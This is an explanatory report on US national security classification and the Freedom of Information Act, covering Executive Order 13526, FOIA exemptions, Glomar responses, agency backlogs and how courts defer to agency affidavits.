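# Freedom of Information Exemptions and Declassification as Channels of Public Oversight

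## How information becomes classified and how the public can ask for it

Freedom of information laws and declassification rules are the main legal ways for the public to learn what a government has done in secret. In the United States, officials protect information by classifying it, which means formally marking it as potentially damaging to national security if released. People outside the government can still obtain some of it by filing requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), suing when an agency refuses, asking for a review of a particular classified record, or waiting for old files to lose their protection. They can also read the statistics that agencies publish about secret activities. In 2026 these procedures came to matter for artificial intelligence, through a lawsuit over the secret framework the US government uses to review AI models.

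How much the public can learn through any of these channels depends partly on choices officials made when they classified the information, including the reason they gave and the date they set for declassification.

### The legal basis

The President sets the rules for classifying and declassifying information. President Obama set the current ones in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Presidents Trump and Biden kept, according to the Department of Justice's *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act*, a training course for the staff who process requests. The order was still in force on August 17, 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), which sets procedures under the order. ISOO is the National Archives unit that oversees classification across the government and reports on it to the President.

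Nuclear weapons information is the notable exception, because Congress legislated on it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper argues that Congress should put the rest of the classification system into statute too, as the bipartisan Moynihan Commission on government secrecy recommended nearly thirty years ago. Until Congress does so, a President can rewrite most of the system without a vote in Congress.

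Section 1.1 of the order sets four conditions for classifying information. The person classifying it must be an original classification authority, an official with the power to decide that information is classified. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall within a listed subject category. Finally, the official must conclude that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official in significant doubt is not supposed to classify the information, though the same clause creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. Information stays classified even after someone discloses it without authority.

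### Levels, categories and forbidden uses

The three levels differ in the harm that the official expects from disclosure. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if the expected harm is "exceptionally grave damage". An official who cannot decide between two levels must choose the lower one. The order has no scale for telling serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, and agencies disagree even on whether a release would cause any damage. Harper describes the State Department approving documents for release and the CIA then overruling it.

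Expected damage is not enough by itself. The information must also concern at least one of the eight subjects in section 1.4:

- (a) military operations, plans and weapons systems
- (b) foreign government information
- (c) intelligence work, including covert action, its sources and methods, and codes
- (d) US foreign relations and activities abroad, including confidential sources
- (e) science, technology and economics that bear on national security
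- (f) government programs to safeguard nuclear materials or facilities
- (g) the capabilities and weak points of systems, installations, infrastructure, projects, plans or protection services that matter to national security
- (h) the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction

These headings are broad. None mentions software or AI, but a record of what an AI model can do, or of how an attacker could subvert it, would fit most easily under (e) or (g).

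Under Section 1.7, officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to hold back information that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

The ban on classifying information to hide error or embarrassment has limited force because it depends on the agency's motive. A report on a failed operation may embarrass an agency and also reveal a method that an adversary could counter. Section 1.7 allows the agency to classify the report for the second reason, and an outsider who suspects the first will seldom have evidence, since the best evidence is usually in the report. People with authorized access are better placed to object. Under section 1.8, they may challenge a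 classification they believe in good faith to be improper, with a promise of protection from retribution and a right of appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Few challenges reach the panel. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) records one appeal that year, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the agency's decision but ordered it to mark the information more precisely. That count excludes challenges that agencies settled internally.

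Section 1.7 also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal a connection that meets the ordinary tests for classification and that no single item reveals. The Department of Justice course gives the example of an intern who gathers unclassified data on international terrorism from several officials. His superiors notice trends in the finished report whose publication would harm national security, so the report may be classified even though the data in it was unclassified.

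### Original and derivative classification

Original classification is the first decision that a particular fact needs protection. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates can make this decision, and they can delegate that power to other officials in writing. In their reports to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) for fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies listed 1,661 delegations: 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential.

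The official must also set a date or event at which protection ends. If the official cannot determine an earlier date, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Facts that would identify a human source, or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay secret for longer. The document must show its classification level, the responsible official, the agency of origin, the instructions for declassification and a brief reason for classification. It must also mark which portions are classified and which are not.

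Derivative classification occurs when someone reproduces, extracts or summarizes information that is already classified, or marks a new document as a classification guide directs. A guide is an agency's written instructions on which facts about a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. People who classify derivatively do not need original classification authority, but they must respect the original decision and receive training every two years.

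Suppose an official decides that the maximum range of a new radar is Secret, cites category (g), and enters the decision as one line in the radar program's guide. An engineer who gives the range in a test report must then mark that paragraph Secret, as must a budget analyst who repeats the figure in a funding request and a contractor who puts it on a slide. A colleague who summarizes the test report copies the marking, perhaps without ever opening the guide. If the summary draws on several classified sources, it must stay classified for the longest period that applies to any of them. After a few years, thousands of documents may be classified because of that one line, and none of their writers had to ask whether the range still needed protecting.

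The line in the guide can also keep information classified past its first deadline. Under Section 2.2, the usual 25-year limit for documents marked from a guide runs from the date of each document. If the guide still listed the range as classified fifteen years into the radar program, a memo written then could stay secret until forty years after the original decision.

The last government-wide figures are for fiscal year 2017. Harper notes that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones that year, or roughly 800 derivative decisions for every original one. The original count had risen by about half from 39,240 a year earlier, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases its Annual Report to the President* (2017). Agencies estimated the derivative totals by sampling, and ISOO acknowledged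 in its fiscal 2016 report that they had trouble capturing them accurately. ISOO stopped publishing these counts after 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor and inconsistent, so the public has no current figure for how much the government classifies in a year.

### What inspectors found

When President Obama signed the order, agencies were using more than two thousand classification guides, which the Federation of American Scientists called "the detailed operating instructions of the classification system". Federal regulations require each guide to identify the official responsible for it, give a classification level for each element of information and specify when protection ends.

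In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine guides line by line from the Commerce and State Departments and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Only one had no defects. Two lacked a signature or failed to list the appropriate authority, two did not give a level for each element, and one did not properly specify a date or event for declassification. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the guide's user. The sample is small and covers only three agencies, but later reviewers have to rely on these details. If a guide gives no reason for classification, it is hard for them to judge whether the reason still holds.

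ISOO's inspectors also visited five agencies that year and read 161 classified documents, of which 34% contained errors or discrepancies. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents had the wrong duration, or named the wrong authority or source for the classification. These are mostly paperwork errors and do not show that the information should have been released, but without a source list, a reader cannot trace a document back to the decision that made it secret. At one agency, the classification guide met the requirements, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or knew it existed. Four officials there had original classification authority but had made no classification or declassification decisions in nearly 15 years. ISOO concluded that many officials across the government who hold this authority do not need it.

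The inspections also have weaknesses. The National Archives Office of Inspector General's *Information Security Oversight Office Performance Audit* (2024) found that ISOO had not fully documented its controls over data collection or fully defined how it would monitor classification programs. ISOO's figures are the best available to the public, but they rely largely on what agencies choose to report about themselves.

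Agencies can correct bad guidance when they review their guides, which Section 1.9 of the order requires them to do periodically. They must publish an unclassified summary of the results. A successful request from outside can also force a change, because agencies must revise their guides to match ISCAP's rulings, as the Information Security Oversight Office reminded them in August 2026. If the panel declassified the radar's range, the program would have to amend its guide, and people writing new documents would stop marking the figure Secret.

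### The ways to ask

FOIA lets any person, American or foreign, ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, although intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments under the law. Under the U.S. Code (2012), an agency must make records "promptly available" to a requester who reasonably describes them and follows the agency's published procedures. Nine exemptions limit that duty, and Exemption 1 covers properly classified records.

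Someone who already knows of a specific classified record can instead request a mandatory declassification review (MDR), in which the agency must consider whether the record still needs protection. A third route is automatic declassification, in which classified records of permanent historical value lose their protection at 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless an approved exemption applies. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) restates this rule. Agencies reported that 1,384 full-time equivalent staff worked mainly on declassification in fiscal 2024. Of these, 539 handled FOIA requests, 390 handled automatic declassification and 97 handled MDR.

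The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, distinguishes declassification procedures in which the originating agency makes the final decision from those in which the President or Congress does. A President can also release records on his own initiative or authorize an official to do so, and such releases can be fast because they can bypass the usual checks. In July 2026 a former official told Defense One (2026) that the man President Trump had placed at the center of his declassification push might not consult the agencies that produced the records.

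Official deadlines don't reliably show how long the other routes take. More than 1,200 appeals were pending before ISCAP in August 2026, and over half were there because an agency had missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

| Channel | Who starts it | Who decides | Usual delay | What comes out |
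|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA request | Any person | The agency, subject to appeal | 20 working days by law for a first decision; often much longer | Records, often with deletions, or a refusal |
| FOIA lawsuit | A requester whom the agency refused or did not answer | A federal judge | Months to years | An order to release records, or a public explanation of the refusal |
| MDR request | Any person who can identify the record | The agency that classified it | Up to one year for a first decision and 180 days on appeal, if the agency meets its deadlines | The record in full, in part or not at all |
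| Appeal to ISCAP | The MDR requester | A panel drawn from several agencies | Often years; 14 appeals decided in fiscal 2024 | A binding ruling, and any text the panel declassifies |
| Automatic declassification | No request needed | The agency, within exemptions that ISCAP approves | 25 years, or longer for exempt information | Historically valuable records |
| Published statistics | Congress by statute, or the agency by choice | The agency that compiles them | Usually about a year | Totals, without the underlying records |
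| Release by political decision | The President, an official he empowers, or Congress | The President, that official or, in some procedures, Congress | No fixed period | Whatever the decision-maker selects |

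## How an agency refuses a request on national security grounds

An agency can refuse a FOIA request at several stages, and it often cites more than one exemption for the same passage. A requester can therefore prove that a record should never have been classified and still not receive it.

### From the request to the appeal

Suppose a journalist asks the Air Force for the test report on the new radar, in which the engineer marked the range Secret. The FOIA office first checks whether the request describes a record well enough for staff to look for it. Many requests end at this check or another early step. The CIA closed 2,603 requests in fiscal 2024, according to its *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024*. Of these, it rejected 543 because they did not reasonably describe the records and 478 for other procedural faults, and it found no records for another 440.

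The office then puts the request in a queue, with a slower queue for large or complicated requests. Staff handle the requests in each queue in order of arrival. A journalist can ask for faster treatment by showing an urgent need to inform the public, but the CIA granted one such request in fiscal 2024 and denied 105. By law, the office has 20 working days to decide, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances.

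The agency then searches for the records. But if officials already know that an exemption would cover every record that fits the request, they can refuse the whole category without searching, as described in the Department of Justice training course.

Once the Air Force has found the report, it may not be free to decide alone. If the report quotes an assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Air Force sends it there for consultation, and the DIA sends it back with its views on what to withhold. If the whole document came from the DIA, the Air Force can refer it, and the DIA then answers the journalist directly. Either way the request joins a second queue. The DIA had 218 consultations pending at the end of fiscal 2025, the oldest from April 2018, according to the Department of War's *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. (The Defense Department has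 used the name Department of War since 2025.)

A reviewer then compares the report line by line with the classification guide and blacks out what is exempt. Under FOIA, the agency must release any "reasonably segregable" part, so it should release a paragraph about the test schedule even if it withholds the range.

Reviewers can also withhold facts that look harmless by arguing that an adversary could combine them with others. This is called the mosaic argument. The Justice Department course describes a log of tracking numbers, each with a date and a geographic abbreviation. Nothing in the log is classified, but the agency may classify and withhold it because combining it with public information could reveal a secret. The mosaic argument weakens the duty to release the remaining text, because an outsider cannot easily prove that a detail would be useless to an adversary.

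The refusal letter names the exemptions and explains how to appeal within the agency. The journalist has at least 90 days to appeal, and the agency then has 20 working days to rule. In practice, outcomes and response times vary widely between agencies. The CIA decided 130 appeals in fiscal 2024, fully upheld its first decision in 106, and took a median of 688.5 working days. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, fully upheld 90 of 135 decisions in fiscal 2025 and took a median of 15 working days. The office that serves the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff reversed or sent back 116 of 209, but took a median of 441 working days. A successful appeal may produce only a new search. If the appeal fails, or the agency misses its deadline, the journalist can sue.

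### The two parts of Exemption 1

Exemption 1 covers matters that the President has authorized officials to keep secret in the interest of national defense or foreign policy, "under criteria established by an Executive order". The record must also be "in fact properly classified pursuant to such Executive order". The Department of Justice notes in its guide to the exemption that a record does not qualify merely because an official could have classified it.

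Congress added the second condition in 1974 in response to a Supreme Court decision. The original 1966 Act exempted anything "specifically required by Executive order to be kept secret". In 1971 Representative Patsy Mink of Hawaii and 32 colleagues in Congress asked for the advice President Nixon had received about a planned underground nuclear test on Amchitka Island in Alaska. The administration refused, saying that some of the documents were classified and that internal advice was confidential. An appeals court told the trial judge to read the classified papers privately and see whether he could separate out any parts for release.

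The Supreme Court reversed that order in *EPA v. Mink* (1973). It held that the government needed to show only that an official had classified the documents under an executive order. Under Exemption 1, judges could not review whether the classification was justified. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but observed that Congress had left no way to question a decision to classify, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt that decision might have been". The government had already carried out the test in November 1971.

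Congress rewrote the exemption in 1974. It added the words "in fact properly classified", told judges to decide withholding disputes afresh and let them read disputed records in private. It also put the burden of proof on the agency and required it to release any text that could be separated from the exempt material. President Ford vetoed the bill, arguing that judges lacked the expertise to second-guess decisions about military and intelligence secrets, and Congress overrode him that November. The amendments let judges reject a classification, but judges have rarely done so and usually defer to the agency.

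Congress let the executive branch set the standard. Because the exemption refers to criteria in an executive order, a new order changes what the exemption covers. Courts normally judge a record by the order in force when an official classified it. An agency may reconsider the record under a newer order, but a court ordinarily cannot make it do so.

A record is "properly" classified only if the information meets the order's substantive conditions and officials followed its procedures. Procedural mistakes seldom lead to release, because an official with the right authority can review the record during the lawsuit and certify that it qualifies now. When the group Judicial Watch sued for images of Osama bin Laden's body, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in 2013 that later reviews had cured any defect in the original classification. Government inspectors found marking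 errors in a third of the documents they sampled in fiscal 2024, but such errors would rarely help a requester. An error helps more if it suggests that the agency classified the record for a forbidden reason, such as hiding a violation of law.

### Classifying a record after someone asks for it

Section 1.7(d) of Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify information after receiving a request for it, provided that nobody with proper authority has already disclosed it to the public. The agency can do this with records that were never classified and with records whose classification has expired.

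The order allows an agency to classify information after someone has requested it only if the information meets the usual tests for classification and the agency decides document by document. The agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official must also take part personally or direct the work. In *Canning v. Department of State* (2018), a federal judge applied this last condition to documents the State Department had classified after a request. The judge accepted the classification where a subordinate had told the responsible Under Secretary about the decisions, giving him a chance to disagree, but not where the department had only promised to tell him later.

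But the same ruling confirmed that an agency need not explain its timing or say what had changed to make an unclassified document sensitive. This makes abuse hard to detect. Many late classifications have an innocent explanation, since an employee may have written about a secret subject in an ordinary email that nobody with classification authority read until the request came in. But an agency could also classify an email because it was embarrassing, and the requester would see the same result.

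Reclassifying information that the government has already declassified and released is much harder, so publication protects public access far better than the absence of a classification stamp does. The agency head must personally determine in writing that reclassification is necessary to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage" to national security, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The agency must also report the action to the National Security Advisor and to ISOO.

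### The exemptions agencies claim alongside it

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal law protects. That law must leave the agency no discretion, or else set criteria for withholding or name the types of information concerned. Congress must also have cited the exemption explicitly in any such law passed after October 28, 2009. The laws that intelligence agencies use most are older and very broad:

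| Law | What it protects | Times cited |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Act, section 102A(i) | Intelligence sources and methods | CIA 842; NSA 651 |
| CIA Act of 1949, section 6 | The CIA's organization and functions, and its employees' names, titles, salaries and numbers | CIA 843; NSA 14 |
| National Security Agency Act of 1959, section 6 | The NSA's organization, functions and activities, and information about its employees | NSA 1,005 |
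| Criminal code, section 798 | Classified information about codes and communications intelligence | NSA 649 |

*CIA figures are for fiscal 2024 and NSA figures for fiscal 2025.*

Apart from section 798, these laws do not depend on whether the information is classified. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the CIA could withhold the names of people and institutions that had done research for MKULTRA, its Cold War program of experiments on controlling human behavior. They counted as intelligence sources even if the CIA had never promised them confidentiality. The NSA's statute does not require the agency to show that disclosure would do harm. The ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment does not help the requester here, because it restricts only classification.

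The CIA can refuse requests for its operational files at an even earlier stage. These files document how it conducts foreign intelligence operations, runs its technical collection systems and vets its sources. The CIA Information Act of 1984 lets the Director exempt them from search and review as well as disclosure, so the agency doesn't have to locate a record or consider whether it is still sensitive. Exceptions include requests by Americans for information about themselves and requests about the subject matter of an official investigation into illegal or improper intelligence activity. The CIA must reconsider which files qualify at least every ten years.

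Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside parties, including contractors. The Supreme Court broadened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that a company need not prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Agencies generally notify the company before they release its information, and the company can sue to stop them. A contractor's design files or test data could therefore stay secret even if they had no military value.

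Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a private party could not obtain from an agency in a lawsuit. Its best-known part, the deliberative process privilege, covers advice, drafts and recommendations that officials produce before a decision. The privilege does not cover the final policy an agency applies, and since 2016 agencies cannot use it for records created 25 years or more before the request. Exemption 5 also protects confidential communications between agencies and their lawyers. Courts have allowed agencies to withhold legal analysis under Exemption 1 when it is too closely tied to classified facts to release on its own.

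These exemptions can cover exactly the same information. If a judge decided that the radar's range was never properly classified, the Air Force might still withhold it under a law on technical data with military or space applications, which defense agencies cited 221 times in fiscal 2025. Exemption 4 could cover the manufacturer's design data, and Exemption 5 could cover a colonel's advice on whether to buy more radars. The journalist might therefore receive only the test schedule, even after winning on Exemption 1.

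The agencies' own figures suggest that this problem is common. In fiscal 2024 the CIA withheld some or all of the requested material under the exemptions in 846 cases. It cited Exemption 3 in 845 and Exemption 1 in 830, so it almost always claimed both. In fiscal 2025 the NSA withheld material in 1,053 cases, citing its own secrecy statute 1,005 times and Exemption 1 only 740 times. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, relied even less on classification. Of the 274 cases in which it withheld material, it cited Exemption 3 in 250 and Exemption 1 in 59, according to its *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Exemption 1 is therefore seldom the only obstacle at these agencies, although the counts do not show whether two exemptions covered the same passage.

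### The foreseeable-harm rule

In 2016, Congress tried to stop agencies from withholding information merely because an exemption fits. The FOIA Improvement Act allows an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The rule has had the most effect on Exemption 5. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit rejected generic statements that releasing drafts would discourage frank discussion, and required an explanation tied to the particular records.

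The 2016 foreseeable-harm rule applies to Exemption 1 but adds little to it. An official can classify information only if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, so an agency that can defend the classification will usually have described a foreseeable harm. In a case the *Washington Post* brought against the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a federal judge held in 2021 that the explanations supporting Exemption 1 also satisfied the rule. It could be argued that the rule requires more, since the order's test is whether disclosure "could" reasonably be expected to cause damage and the statute's is whether it "would" cause harm. But courts have shown little interest in demanding more certainty, and accept that any prediction of harm to national security is partly speculative.

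Congress specified that the rule does not require disclosure of information covered by Exemption 3, which gives intelligence agencies another reason to cite their secrecy statutes. Neither exemption requires the agency to weigh the value of disclosure to the public. The executive order says that the public interest may outweigh the need for secrecy in exceptional cases, but the agency makes that judgment.

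### Neither confirming nor denying

An agency can also give a Glomar response, in which it refuses to confirm or deny that the requested records exist. Unlike the refusals described so far, this response does not indicate that the agency may have something to withhold.

The term "Glomar response" comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor. The cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes would use it to mine the seabed. When reporters learned of the project, the CIA tried to persuade news organizations not to publish the story. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of those efforts. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny US involvement in the ship's activities, and that whether any such records existed was itself classified Secret.

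Phillippi sued. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency could give such an answer, but required the CIA to first justify its position in a public statement, in as much detail as it could safely give, so that Phillippi could contest it. The judge should consider secret evidence only after that. The government later dropped its refusal to confirm the CIA's role and released some of the documents, and in 1981 the same court allowed it to withhold the rest.

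To give a Glomar response, the agency must show that the existence of records is itself exempt information. For instance, if the NSA admitted to holding a file on a named foreign official, the official could infer that the agency was watching him. The agency must also give the same response when it has no file. If it said "no records" in those cases, everyone would take a refusal to answer to mean that a file existed.

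A fact can be exempt without being classified. In 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the NSA for its communications with Google about cybersecurity, after hackers in China attacked the company. The NSA gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that it had any such records, and cited Exemption 3 and the National Security Agency Act of 1959. The D.C. Circuit upheld the response in 2012, reasoning that even acknowledging such communications could reveal information about the agency's activities. An intelligence agency could respond in the same way to a request about its dealings with an AI developer.

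A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already officially acknowledged the records. The acknowledgment must come from the President, someone acting at the President's direction, or the agency that received the request. Leaks and statements by former officials or other agencies do not count. The American Civil Liberties Union met this test in 2013, when the D.C. Circuit found that public remarks by the President and senior officials had made it implausible for the CIA to deny any interest in drone strikes. The CIA then admitted that it had records but still withheld their contents, which the same court allowed in 2016.

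FOIA's exclusions let agencies reveal even less about a few kinds of records. Agencies may respond as though the Act did not apply to certain law enforcement records, or to FBI records on foreign intelligence or international terrorism whose existence is classified. The requester receives what looks like an ordinary reply that the agency found nothing. Agencies used exclusions of all kinds only 75 times in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The standard annual reports do not count Glomar responses, so the public cannot tell how many of the CIA's 767 complete refusals in fiscal 2024 were of this kind.

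### Backlogs and waiting times

Agencies across the government had 339,671 overdue requests at the end of fiscal 2025, 27% more than a year earlier. Staff cuts probably contributed. The number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell 16% over the same period, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the National Archives office that acts as FOIA ombudsman. Agencies also received about 14% more requests than in the previous year.

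Defense and intelligence agencies differ from the rest of the government mainly in how often they refuse requests in full. Of the requests decided by applying the exemptions, agencies as a whole denied 6% in full, while the CIA denied 78%.

| Agency | Overdue requests a year earlier | Overdue requests at year's end | Median working days, complex requests | Share refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
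| Department of War, all components | 21,436 | 30,476 | 27.5 | 9% |
| NSA | 2,255 | 2,292 | 927 | 67% |
| DIA | 1,064 | 1,182 | 466 | 15% |
| Cyber Command | 92 | 71 | 446.5 | 35% |
| ODNI | 747 | 1,204 | 20 | 58% |
| CIA (fiscal 2024) | 3,844 | 4,879 | 108.5 | 78% |

*Figures are for fiscal 2025 except the CIA's. The last column counts only requests that the agency decided by applying the exemptions.*

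The 42% rise in the Department of War's backlog is probably overstated. The Army accounts for 8,324 of the 9,040 additional requests, and it appears to have counted all its pending requests as overdue, since its backlog and its total of pending requests are both 11,474. Yet the same report lists 645 simple Army requests that had been waiting a median of nine working days, well within the legal limit. Without the Army, the department's backlog rose by about 4%. Even so, GAO (2026), Congress's auditing agency, told the House Armed Services Committee in June that the department continued to have trouble meeting FOIA's deadlines and that its backlog was growing.

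The median times can understate the wait because they cover only finished requests. ODNI's median for complex requests was 20 working days, but half of the 1,108 complex requests still open there had been waiting at least 441 working days. At the CIA, complex requests that led to the release of any information took a median of 472.5 working days, more than four times the median for all complex requests.

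The NSA's median of 927 working days is more than three and a half years, and some requests take far longer. The agency's oldest open request at the end of fiscal 2025 dated from May 2011. In April 2025, the CIA released records to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, in response to a request from August 2013.

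## What courts do when a refusal is challenged

A requester who sues can ask a federal judge to overrule the agency. FOIA requires the judge to decide the matter "de novo", meaning without presuming that the agency was right, and requires the agency to prove that its refusal was justified. Yet in national security cases judges mostly ask whether the agency's explanation is plausible, and requesters seldom win.

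### How "substantial weight" entered the law

Congress provided for fresh (de novo) review in the original 1966 Act, but courts soon began deferring to officials on classified records. When Congress overturned the *Mink* decision in 1974, it reaffirmed de novo review for those records but also gave judges a new reason to defer. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) recounts that President Ford wanted the law to presume that a classification was proper, and to let judges reject it only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", the most deferential of the usual standards for reviewing agencies' decisions. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills refused. In its report, it repeated that review would be de novo and that the burden would stay on the government. But it also noted that the defense and foreign policy departments have "unique insights" into the harm a disclosure might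 do, and it therefore expected courts to "accord substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit, or sworn written statement, about a record's classified status.

Those words are not in the Act itself. Some scholars think the committee added them only to avoid a veto by President Ford, who vetoed the bill anyway. By contrast, the Senate's report on its own bill urged judges to look past a "Secret" stamp to the "inherent justification" for it.

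The D.C. Circuit did most to settle what the phrase means, partly because any requester may sue in Washington. In *Ray v. Turner* (1978), it confirmed that judges could read disputed records, but only if they still had doubts after giving the affidavit substantial weight. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), a case about the CIA's bills from private lawyers, the court said that judges "lack the expertise necessary to second-guess such agency opinions" in a typical case. A judge who found the agency's account plausible was not to investigate further to see whether he agreed with it.

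*Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981), a suit over the *Glomar Explorer*, gave the test its lasting form. The government wins on its affidavits if they meet three conditions:

- They explain the withholding in reasonably specific detail.
- They show that the information logically falls within the exemption.
- Neither contrary evidence nor evidence of bad faith undermines them.

In *Van Z. Krikorian v. Department of State*, Judge Henderson (1993) applied these principles to a dispute about the Armenian genocide. In 1982 a State Department magazine had printed a note saying that the department did not endorse "allegations" of genocide, which contradicted longstanding US policy. Krikorian asked for the records behind the note. The D.C. Circuit relied on the department's descriptions in accepting that all seven documents withheld under Exemption 1 contained classified information, but it sent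 the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether the department could release parts of them. The department had stated in its own affidavit that "portions" of one memorandum came from a foreign government, which implied that other portions did not.

*Krikorian* illustrates that courts defer to an agency's prediction of harm but still expect the agency to account for each part of a document and to search properly. That deference has since grown. In *Morley v. CIA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency need offer "little proof or explanation" as long as its claim of proper classification is plausible. This standard is close to the presumption that Ford requested and Congress refused to enact.

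In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Joel Brodsky, a former lawyer seeking FBI records about his work as an informant, argued that judges should also stop deferring to agencies' affidavits. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in a footnote in *Joel A. Brodsky v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), reasoning that *Loper Bright* concerned questions of law, while the weight of an official's sworn statement is a question of fact. The ruling sets no precedent, and the case did not involve Exemption 1, but FOIA Advisor, a website on information law, had already drawn the same distinction. It expected *Loper Bright* to affect how judges interpret the secrecy statutes behind Exemption 3, but treated the "substantial weight" given to agency affidavits as a separate kind of deference.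 The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seventh Circuit Declines to Apply Loper Bright to Modify Standard of Appellate* (2025) accepts that the ruling is consistent with *Loper Bright*, but argues that deference on national security undermines the fresh review Congress promised.

### From the affidavit to the judgment

A FOIA case rarely has a trial or witnesses. Once the agency has processed the request, it asks for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the parties have no real dispute about the facts. It supports the motion with an affidavit from an official who has reviewed the records. The requester usually files a competing motion without having seen the withheld records.

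The agency also normally supplies a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. Agencies could once file a general affidavit and leave the judge to review the documents without an opponent to point out weak claims. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), which gave the index its name, the D.C. Circuit required agencies to itemize what they had withheld and match each claim to a part of a document. In a suit over the radar report, one entry might describe a paragraph on page 14 as a performance figure, classified Secret because it concerns a weapons system. The journalist could then argue that the manufacturer had already advertised the figure.

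An index helps only if it is specific. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor whose work Perlin discusses, found that many indexes consist of stock phrases. Lawyers then spend their time disputing whether the index is detailed enough instead of whether the record should be secret. Courts also cite the index as a reason to refuse discovery, the stage of an ordinary lawsuit in which each side can question the other and demand documents. Sometimes the requester gets only part of the index. The FBI gave Brodsky a redacted one, and the Seventh Circuit approved because the full version might have let him infer who the bureau's sources were.

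If an agency cannot publicly explain a refusal without revealing the information it is withholding, it can submit a second affidavit that only the judge sees. Courts first require the agency to make the public record as complete as possible. The Department of Justice cites a 2012 ruling in which a judge accepted that even the date, author and page count of a record were properly classified.

The judge can also read the records in private, which is called in camera review. Congress expected this to be "necessary and appropriate" in many situations, according to the 1974 committee report. The D.C. Circuit now calls it "a last resort" in national security cases and holds that a judge should not do it when the affidavits are adequate. Some trial judges are more willing to do it, including a federal judge in Florida who agreed in 2005 to read NSA records to settle an "uneasiness" that the agency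 had claimed too much.

In 1981 the *Washington Post* requested records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages, so the judge appointed a special master, an outside expert who examined a sample. Courts rarely do this. Seven years into the lawsuit, the special master questioned several withholdings. The Defense Department reviewed them again and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. The department had not disclosed in its affidavits or Vaughn index that it was withholding a published news story.

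Most cases never receive that much scrutiny. The D.C. Circuit's *Accuracy in Media v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) ended a lawsuit that began in 2014 over the attack on US facilities in Benghazi, Libya. The plaintiffs had made more than three dozen requests to five agencies and received hundreds of documents. One of them, Roger Aronoff, believed the agencies were hiding an order telling security personnel not to respond. He asked to send the Defense Department a written question. The courts refused because he offered only speculation against the government's affidavits, which courts presume officials make in good faith.

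The plaintiffs did win one ruling, when a magistrate judge found that the FBI had given inadequate reasons for refusing to confirm or deny that it had certain records. The FBI dropped that response, searched, and acknowledged that it had interviews with people who had been in Benghazi. It then withheld all of the interviews under the exemption for law enforcement investigations, and the appeals court upheld that decision. After twelve years, the plaintiffs had learned that the interviews existed but had not received any of them.

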